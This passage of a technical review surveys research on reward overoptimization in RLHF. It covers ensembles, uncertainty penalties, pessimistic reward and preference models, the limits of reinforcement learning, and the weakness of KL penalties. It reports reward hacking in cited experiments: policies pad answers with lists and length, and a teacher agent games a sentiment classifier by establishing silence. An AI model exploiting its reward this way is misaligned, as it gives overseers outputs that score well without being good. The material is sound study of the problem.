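| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which one model overrates | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, which all models score correctly | 1.5 | 1.5 each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
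| C, which all models overrate | 1 | 6 each | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Between A and B, the mean picks A, which is worse, and both pessimistic rules pick B. If C is also available, all three rules pick it, because its five scores are identical and there is no disagreement to penalize.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate.

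With best-of-n and proxies of 44 million parameters, all three rules reached a higher final gold score than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline under either pessimistic rule up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, but it did decline under the mean rule with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The pessimistic rules reduced it, but removed it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, removing it took a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. These results somewhat overstate how well every method would work in practice, because Coste and colleagues chose each KL weight by its final gold score, which a developer would not have. They also chose λ by performance, although many values worked about as well.

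They also tracked the variance of the five scores during PPO. With clean labels, it almost tripled when the policy optimized the mean. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times under the mean but only about 20% under the variance penalty. So disagreement rose as the policy moved away from the data, as an uncertainty signal should. A low variance at the end of a penalized run is harder to interpret, because the policy may have found answers that all five models score correctly or answers like C.

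### What separate pretraining changed

Answers like C are more likely if models that share a pretrained base also share mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

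The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. A model's top choices also got higher scores from models with the same pretraining than from models with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the labels do not determine how a reward model should score unfamiliar answers. Its scores there depend partly on the representations it acquired in pretraining, and fine-tuning with a new seed starts from the same representations.

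Combining scores from different reward models is also difficult because the labels fix only the differences between each model's scores. One model might give two answers 1 and 3 while another gives them 12 and 11. The lowest score for each answer would then come from the first model, and the second would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small loss term that pushes the two scores in each labelled pair towards a sum of zero.

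In the best-of-n experiments on the Reddit summaries, a larger reward model served as the judge. The selected answer beat one from the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separate-pretraining ensemble. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's scores eventually fell in many runs with single models and with shared-pretraining ensembles. With separate pretraining, they fell only when the ensemble consisted of the smallest models.

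That judge had been trained on the same human labels as the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they used PaLM-2-Large, which had not been trained on those labels, as the judge.

Pessimism itself made little difference in these experiments. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked as well as any other rule, and taking the lowest score was generally worse, although the pessimistic rules did slightly better with the smaller models on the Reddit task. Coste and colleagues had found a clear advantage for pessimism with noisy synthetic labels. Much of an ensemble's benefit may come from averaging out individual errors.

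Ensembles also failed to stop several specific kinds of reward hacking, even with separate pretraining:

- On a task that rewarded helpful replies, about 8% of the labelled answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were.
- On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text.
- When a factual-consistency model supplied the reward, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contain an error.

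Every model in the ensemble gave these features high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction. The text-length example is an extreme case, because five straight lines fitted to the same labels would be identical, so their variance at five pages would be zero.

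### Cheaper measures of unfamiliarity

Five reward models also need about five times as much memory and computation as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving one language model several output layers, training each as a separate reward model, and taking the lowest of their scores. These output layers probably share more errors than separate models would, because they all depend on the same earlier layers.

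*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to add an uncertainty estimate to a reward model that already exists, using only its last layer. That layer computes a weighted sum of features φ, and statisticians have a standard formula for the uncertainty of such a sum:

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{\varphi^\top\Big(cI+\sum_i\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\varphi}$$

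Here the φᵢ are the features of the labelled answers, I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. Suppose c = 1 and there are two features, and all 100 labelled answers have a value of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Another answer with these values has an uncertainty of 0.10. An answer with values of 5 and 0 has an uncertainty of 0.50, and one with values of 0 and 1 has an uncertainty of 1.00.

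Unlike the spread of an ensemble, this measure grows with distance from the data even with a single model. But it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. In the text-length example, that assumption led to a penalty of 2.3 on a score that was 20 too high. The measure also cannot detect unusual properties of an answer that the earlier layers don't represent.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance in a representation that they design for the purpose. Their reward model, InfoRM, has to pass everything it uses through a compressed internal representation z, and training rewards it for keeping information that predicts people's choices and discarding the rest. They then record z for many answers from the starting model, and calculate their mean μ and covariance Σ. The squared *Mahalanobis distance*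 of a new answer is

$$d^2=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting model's answers vary little. Suppose z has two dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer 3 away from the mean in the first dimension has a squared distance of 9, and about 1% of ordinary answers are at least that far away. An answer 0.5 away in the second dimension has a squared distance of 25, and fewer than one ordinary answer in 100,000 is at least that far away.

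Miao and colleagues use GPT-4 to identify answers that hacked the reward, and find that these are consistently outliers by this measure across four language models and 15 datasets. They add the distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning and prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the space of z. They also track the share of the policy's answers that are so distant that fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be as far out, and use it to choose settings or stop training early. Developers can calculate this share without a gold reward, a practical advantage over Coste and colleagues' way of choosing settings.

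When GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's, policies trained with InfoRM did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and adding the distance penalty improved them further. But Miao and colleagues measure distance from the starting model's answers, not from the labelled ones. If the labelled answers came from another source, a kind of answer that labellers had judged many times could still count as an outlier.

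### A penalty on answers that are hard to predict

In reinforcement learning, *curiosity* methods encourage an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching states that a small network predicts badly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reversed the sign of that reward and applied it to best-of-n. Their method, which they call caution, has three steps:

1. They freeze the reward model and read off the features T(x, y) that it computes at its tenth layer.
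2. They train a smaller network P to predict these features for answers that the language model wrote to a set of training problems.
3. For a new prompt, they choose the answer with the highest penalized score:

$$R(x,y)-\lambda\,\big\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\big\|^2$$

The predictor needs no human labels, and it should be accurate on answers like those it trained on and inaccurate elsewhere. Yu and colleagues put the score and the penalty on the same scale. In the experiments, λ sets the mix, from only the reward model at 0 to only the penalty at 1.

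The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K's school math problems, but was also tested on MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

| Problems and number of samples | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
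| GSM8K, best N | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K, N = 512 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500, best N | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MATH-500, N = 512 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, best N | 17.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

Caution clearly reduces the damage at N = 512. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement on GSM8K by comparing their method at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. The improvement is 13% when both use N = 512. They also write that accuracy rises steadily with N, but the combined score ends 1.5 points below its peak.

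The "penalty only" column is more informative because it resembles the control that Li and colleagues recommended for offline algorithms. Choosing the most predictable answer and ignoring the reward model was nearly as accurate as the full method on GSM8K and more accurate on the other two sets. Yu and colleagues attribute part of this to formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and typical answers followed it more often than the elaborate ones that the reward model scored highly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward model overrates odd answers, but weaker evidence that a penalty can make the reward model useful again.

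In these experiments, more accurate predictors were worse detectors. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the error of simpler ones on ordinary answers, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78% to 80% with them and 81% to 82% with the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the better predictors also being accurate on unfamiliar answers. When a randomly initialized network replaced the reward model's features, as in some curiosity methods, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%.

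They also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model, where the reward model is right about familiar features and the true reward doesn't depend on any others. To see why, suppose that in the earlier example of 100 answers with noisy scores, the error Z is the strength of one unfamiliar feature, and the penalty can measure its size. Subtracting |Z| from each score raises the winner's average quality from 1.77 to about 2.3, out of a possible 2.51. This advantage depends largely on the assumption that unfamiliar features never improve an answer, which would be false for a policy that could learn to write better answers than any in the data.

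### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Conservative Q-learning builds pessimism into the critic during training, and Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do the same with a reward model. Their method, PET, begins with an ordinary reward model R and continues to train it to minimize

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{best of }64)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{reference answer})\big]\Big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(R)$$

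"Best of 64" is the answer that R scores highest among 64 samples, and 𝓛 is the usual loss for predicting people's choices. If R gives this answer 5 and the reference answer 2, training reduces the gap unless doing so makes the labelled choices less probable. The gap therefore remains if labellers often preferred answers like the best of 64, and closes if no labels provide evidence about such answers. PET needs no separate measure of uncertainty because the labels determine how far each score can fall.

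Xu and colleagues claim that such a reward model makes a KL penalty unnecessary. They tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO to summarize Reddit posts and having another language model judge its summaries against human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
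| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

PET prevented the collapse that occurred when PPO optimized the ordinary reward model freely, so the claim holds in this experiment, but PET did no better than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. All the win rates against human summaries are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with 500 test posts. If so, each has a standard error of about 2 points, and a difference of 0.6 points is too small to be meaningful.

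More interestingly, a policy 114 nats from the reference can still be good, which agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that the direction a policy moves matters as well as the distance. Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain this, because it compares only best-of-n policies, and a best-of-64 policy is at most 3.2 nats from its base policy. The theorem also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

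The second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model that labelled the training pairs also scored the results, so the true reward was known. PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. This is better evidence than the results on summaries, but a positive tone is a much simpler target than a good answer.

### Pessimism about comparisons

DPO has no separate reward model to make pessimistic. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a bad answer can mislead DPO and similar methods, even if the data covers the good answers well. If a poor answer appears in one comparison and happens to win, the Bradley-Terry model fits that result better the higher the answer's score goes, without limit. Only the penalty for leaving the reference policy restrains the score. The paper concludes that this penalty is not pessimistic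 enough, including in the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them by a worst-case rule that favours answers on which they agree. The lucky comparison can then affect only one of the policies. For problems small enough to treat every answer separately, their guarantee depends only on how well the data covers the policy used for comparison, as in the pessimism theorem. Unlike the chi-squared method, theirs doesn't require the reference policy to have written the labelled answers.

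Some developers replace the reward model with a *preference model* p(y₁, y₂), which takes two answers and predicts the probability that people prefer y₁. It can represent preferences that no single score can, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The policy then learns to beat an opponent, usually a version of itself. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows that the obvious way to add pessimism to this training backfires.

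Their example has three answers. The labels establish that y₁ always beats y₂, and no comparison includes y₃. Always writing y₁ seems sensible, but a pessimistic evaluation gives that policy a score of 0, because it lets the opponent write y₃ and assumes that y₃ always wins. The best worst-case score is 1/4, which the policy gets by writing y₁ half the time and the unjudged y₃ half the time. If the opponent can write only y₁ and y₂, always writing y₁ is the best policy, with a worst-case score of 1/2.

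Gupta and colleagues' practical algorithm is P3O (pessimistic preference-based policy optimization). The policy π and the preference model p train against each other on the objective

$$\max_\pi\,\min_p\;\; p(\pi,\bar\pi)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\,D_{\text{data}}(p_{\text{fit}}\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is the probability that an answer from π beats one from the opponent π̄, a moving average of recent policies. The last term is a KL divergence that penalizes p for differing from p_fit, the model that best fits the labels, on pairs like the labelled ones. Elsewhere p can fall without penalty, so the policy gains only from advantages that the labels support. PRPO applies the same objective to an ordinary reward model through the Bradley-Terry formula. The full method also mixes the data distribution into the opponent, but Gupta and colleagues omitted this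 in their language model experiments because the reference policy was already similar to the data distribution.

The experiments had no gold reward and used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. The table gives the share of direct comparisons that each method won on two tasks. REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and Nash-EMA optimizes a preference model without pessimism.

| Opponent | P3O, summaries | PRPO, summaries | P3O, helpful replies | PRPO, helpful replies |
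|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 60% | 69% | 62% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 58% | 54% | 46% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 58% | 33% | 24% |

On summaries, both pessimistic methods won clearly, and their summaries stayed about as long as those people had preferred in the data, while the other methods' summaries were longer. On helpful replies, Nash-EMA beat both, and REINFORCE beat PRPO. Gupta and colleagues argue that the judge, like Nash-EMA, was biased towards length, since Nash-EMA's replies were about 1.5 times as long and more than half of them were lists. When they asked the judge to value conciseness too, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the ranking depends on the wording of the judge's instructions.

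In the summarization experiments, REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence than P3O and PRPO did, but only its summaries grew too long. A small KL divergence again did not mean that the policy had really improved.

### Whether the penalty keeps up with the optimizer

| Method | What stands in for the error | What judged the results | How the researchers set the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
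| Coste and colleagues | Spread of five scores | Gold reward | Best final gold score |
| Miao and colleagues | Distance from the starting model's answers | GPT-4 | Share of outliers can guide it |
| Yu and colleagues | Error in predicting features | Correct answers | Tried several weights on GSM8K |
| Xu and colleagues | How far the labels let a score fall | A language model; the true reward for film reviews | Value from earlier work |
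| Gupta and colleagues | How far the labels let a preference fall | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Best evaluation score |

Checking against correct answers is the most trustworthy evaluation here, because a wrong sum is wrong whatever score a model gives it. Developers can also collect some problems with known answers and tune on those. They can't do this for a gold reward, and for open-ended writing they would have to tune against a language model or pay for human judgements of each setting.

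A penalty tuned on one kind of prompt may also be too small for another. When Yu and colleagues used both the score and the penalty, accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak on GSM8K, on which the predictor had been trained, and 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard. With the penalty alone, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell only 0.9 points. The reward model's errors had grown much more than the penalty, so the weight that was nearly right for GSM8K was far too low for BIG-Bench Hard.

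Optimization can find the errors that even a well-tuned uncertainty signal misses. In the earlier rare-flaw example, one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that adds 100 points to its score. Suppose the signal detects 99% of the flawed answers and rules them out. The chance that best-of-1,000 includes an undetected flaw falls from 63% to 1%, but for best-of-100,000 it is 63% again. The signal has delayed the failure by a factor of 100 in n, or about 4.6 nats. Reinforcement learning can go much further than that, because once the policy has written one undetected flawed answer, training makes similar answers more common.

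## How pretrained models differ from offline agents

An offline agent usually starts from random parameters, learns from one log, and trains its critic on the critic's own predictions. A language model starts with knowledge from pretraining, generates new responses during training, and usually optimizes a fixed reward model. Most of these differences make overoptimization milder than extrapolation error in offline control. But developers keep the language model close to a reference policy, which protects it less than a log of careful human behaviour would.

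### How far an error spreads

Suppose a critic overrates the policy's preferred action by δ in every state, compared with the logged actions. The training target for a logged action then contains an error of γδ. In the next round, the critic's values for logged actions are wrong by that amount too, so the error in the targets grows again. If each round fits its targets exactly, the error e on logged actions settles where

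$$e=\gamma\,(e+\delta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the error is 9.5δ after 10 rounds and 63δ after 100, and it levels off at 99δ. If δ is 0.1 for the robot arm, the critic eventually overestimates the value of ordinary steps by 9.9 on a task whose return cannot exceed 1.

Liu and colleagues note that many methods for language models treat training as a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which each prompt is independent and calls for a single decision. A frozen reward model that scores a finished response once contributes only its own error, δ, because there is no earlier step to which the error could spread. That error can still be large, as in the text-length example, where the prediction for a five-page answer was 20 too high.

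The difference also affects how to interpret a return that rises and then falls. Levine and colleagues show this pattern, which they call "unlearning", for a simulated robot runner trained offline, regardless of dataset size. The curve resembles Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves, but their proxy stayed the same, while the offline critic got worse as its targets became more wrong. A frozen reward model gives a response the same score throughout training, so the gold reward can fall only because the policy writes different responses. Any measurement of the reward model's error on a response therefore stays valid, while a critic's error has to be measured again after every round.

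Language model training often includes a critic too, but a critic that overestimates values does less harm there. In the basic policy-gradient method that Levine and colleagues describe, the update for each sampled action depends on the return that followed it minus a baseline, which can be a critic's estimate of the state's value. The baseline is the same for every action in a state, and the probabilities of those actions always sum to 1, so an error in the baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't favour any action on average. This protection weakens when an algorithm replaces part of the observed return with the critic's prediction, as PPO implementations usually do.

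Errors can accumulate again when the reward model scores individual steps. If it overrates each step by δ and the developer adds up the scores, a 50-step solution is overrated by 50δ, and the policy can gain more by adding steps. Averaging the scores keeps the error at δ.

Long agent tasks are even closer to offline control. Suppose a developer trains a critic to predict whether a coding agent's session will succeed, using logged sessions of 200 actions each. Without discounting, an error of δ at each action can add up to about 200δ. If the final check of success is sound, new sessions would correct the critic, because the agent would try the overrated actions and fail. Levine and colleagues also cite a bound on how far such an agent can drift into unfamiliar situations. If its choice of action differs from the logged behaviour by a KL divergence of ε in each state, the distribution of states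 it visits can differ by on the order of ε/(1 − γ)², or 10,000ε for a discount factor of 0.99. They call the bound very loose, but it has no equivalent for a single answer to a single prompt.

### When unfamiliarity is a matter of degree

The robot arm's log either contains a full-force grip or does not, but a language model gives every response some probability, so calling a response "unseen" requires a threshold. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines one by sampling. A question is within a model's *empirical support* if the model answers it correctly at least once in n attempts. If the chance of a correct answer is one in 1,000, then 256 attempts will include a correct answer 23% of the time, and 8,192 attempts almost always will. A model's empirical support therefore widens as n increases.

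Levine and colleagues describe a constraint that suits this graded notion. It sums the new policy's probability over all actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is at most ε. A policy that puts 2% of its probability on such actions gets a penalty of 0.02, however it divides the other 98%. Behaviour-supported policy optimization uses a similar threshold for each token.

Pretraining also gives a reward model information that the preference data does not contain. Fujimoto and colleagues' offline agents started from random parameters, so everything their critics learned about an action came from the log. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model as computing a weighted sum of features from a pretrained network, 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B. If the labels show that people prefer accurate answers about history, and the features represent accuracy in the same way for chemistry, the reward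 model can give good chemistry answers high scores without being trained on any chemistry labels.

Dai and colleagues' measurements suggest that this transfer is partial. On answers that the labelled data did not support, their proxy kept about a third to just over half of its advantage over guessing. By comparison, the offline critics that Kumar and colleagues tested on Hopper sometimes overestimated returns by trillions.

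Zhang and colleagues showed with high-scoring gibberish that good average accuracy on unfamiliar text is not enough when an optimizer picks the text. The same effect appears on new kinds of problem. On BIG-Bench Hard, Yu and colleagues' reward model almost never chose a correct answer from 512 samples, although it did much better with fewer. Pretraining makes large errors on unfamiliar answers rarer, so an optimizer has to search further to find them.

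### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

If reinforcement learning can only make a language model better at producing responses it could already write, then training has a built-in support constraint. Most of the evidence on this question comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem. Researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to measure what the model is able to solve.

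Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9 percentage points more problems at k = 128 than its trained version. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

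A model can reach a correct final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of the original model's 25 solved problems had at least one valid solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They also found, though on only two problems, that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which supports their claim that training adds no new ways of reasoning.

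Wu and colleagues matched questions one by one, with budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 attempts for most models and 256 for OLMo.

| Trained model | Solved by both models | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

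Sampling the same model twice would produce gains and losses by chance, but in roughly equal numbers, so chance does not explain a ratio of 175 to 48. The starting models, however, had more questions to lose than to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 5.7% of the questions its starting model had failed and failed 6.8% of those its starting model had solved. These results show that training moves the boundary in both directions, with a modest net loss.

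The gains in reliability were much larger. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, though both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. Wu and colleagues used the same starting model and dataset to compare reinforcement learning with supervised training. Supervised training kept or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four, so the limit seems to come from the training method rather than the model. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions could solve problems it could not solve before.

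Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why problems that are too hard teach the model nothing. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the weight of each attempt in the update is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here r_i is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 otherwise, r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of r in the group, and ε is a small constant. If every attempt fails, every weight is zero. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 16 attempts in a group 98% of the time, so the problem hardly affects training. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only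 if the starting model already covers the desired answers well.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for a puzzle about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, and training it with ordinary GRPO made no progress. They then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each program passed, and after about 100 steps went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For roughly 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were correct. Then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

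The starting model had failed all of about 12,800 attempts across the 100 test problems, so its true success rate was probably below one in 4,000. A policy that then succeeds nearly every time has a KL divergence of at least about 8 nats from the starting model. The training used no teacher's solutions, so reinforcement learning can go well beyond what a realistic number of samples from the starting model would reveal, if something rewards the intermediate steps. In separate experiments, Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models' skills transferred to harder and recombined versions of the training problems, but the models mostly failed on problems that needed a new kind of solution.

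Two other results fit this pattern. In *h1* (2025), training on ordinary GSM8K problems didn't take the model beyond what the starting model could already do, but a curriculum of increasingly long problems produced a model that outperformed the starting model even at pass@128. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills if earlier training had taught it each skill separately.

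Cai and colleagues got similar gains with a teacher's help. Across five models, plain reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. When a stronger model also supplied worked solutions to 20 carefully chosen problems in each of three rounds, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the original models. This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because some of the improvement may come from imitating the teacher.

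Training therefore has a loose built-in support constraint. It largely prevents a policy from finding responses like Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, which ordinary sampling would never produce. It does not prevent overlong answers or confident wrong answers, because the starting model already writes these. The constraint becomes looser when the reward gives partial credit. A learned reward model scores every response on a continuous scale, so it may give partial credit for a partial exploit, as Sun and colleagues' test cases did for a partly correct program.

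The constraint keeps the policy near what the starting model can write rather than near the outputs labellers have judged. An explicit KL penalty does not necessarily make the policy more varied. When Yue and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

### A reference policy that predicts text

The policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its reward. How much protection the penalty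 gives therefore depends on the reference policy.

In offline control, the behaviour policy is the one that produced the logged data. If a robot arm's operators never used full force, a policy with a finite KL divergence from their behaviour never will either. A language model's reference policy is a network trained to predict text, usually with further training on good example answers. It gives some probability to things no careful person would do, because nothing in its training text ruled them out.

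Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the KL penalty unreliable for a capable agent. Developers train an imitator to predict trusted people, then use the penalty to keep the agent close to the imitator. Suppose the trusted people never delete a user's files, while the imitator and the agent both do so 1% of the time. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is 0. The trusted people's divergence from the imitator is 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent, but the agent's divergence from the trusted people is infinite.

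Their main theorem concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts how the trusted people act.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on takes whatever actions maximize the reward.
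3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which it needs to describe the event, the reward and a search for the best actions. Its weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
4. Both programs predicted every past action equally well, so past data cannot change this ratio, however much of it there is.

The imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to people starting to maximize the reward after the event. An agent that does exactly this has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator over its whole future. If Δ is 1,000 bits, that is at most 693 nats, or about 0.0007 nats per token over a million tokens, which a developer monitoring the divergence per token would barely notice.

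More training data makes little difference. It leaves fewer events unprecedented, but simple new events keep happening, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest new event still to come gets more complex extraordinarily slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem's most useful lesson is that a fixed total KL budget can allow a permanent change in behaviour, because the switch adds to the KL once and the new behaviour adds little afterwards. The theorem does not show that current models are about to make such a change. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and 693 nats is far more than most training runs allow for one response. The theorem also proves only that a suitable policy exists, not that training would find it.

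Cohen and colleagues tested this with a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student in a written conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent was rewarded for how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Its architecture guaranteed that its KL divergence from the original Mixtral stayed within 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

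The teacher learned to say nothing. If the student also replied with nothing, the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher used enough of the budget in the first few turns to establish mutual silence. Staying silent then added almost nothing to the KL divergence, because the original model predicts that a repeated pattern will continue. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more turns, and so more rewards, into the 256-token limit. With 10 nats, it only partly achieved the silence.

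Ten nats is a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student's worries with silence, so the agent was probably further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total divergence budget, the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose, although the divergence per token fell. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

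This is good evidence that behaviour can change a lot even when the total divergence is small, but the experiment used a very simple reward, one starting conversation and six trained agents, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had learned too little. They acknowledge that the experiment did not test the theorem's claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple. Developers also usually start from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, not from a raw predictor like Mixtral. Such a model would probably fall silent less often, but it would still be an imitator that has to guess in unfamiliar situations.

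The proposed remedy applies pessimism to the reference policy, whereas the methods in the previous section applied it to the reward. The imitator keeps every model of the trusted people that is plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. Suppose three plausible models give action A probabilities of 100%, 90% and 80%, and give action B the rest. The pessimistic imitator gives A 80% and B 0%, and asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the true model is among the three, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the trusted people.

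Cohen and colleagues prove that the requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a real language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because an ensemble may miss some of the plausible models. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same weakness in ensembles of reward models.

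### Reinforcing samples or searching for the maximum

Fujimoto and colleagues trained their offline agents' policies to output the action with the highest critic value, and the critic's gradient moved those policies toward untried actions. Trabucco and colleagues' designs became nonsensical in the same way. Best-of-n also picks the highest-scoring response, but only from n samples.

Policy-gradient methods, including PPO and GRPO, instead learn only from responses the current model has written, as Yue and colleagues note. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward in such training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. The trained model need not have reward as its goal, and training does not search all possible behaviours for the one with the highest reward.

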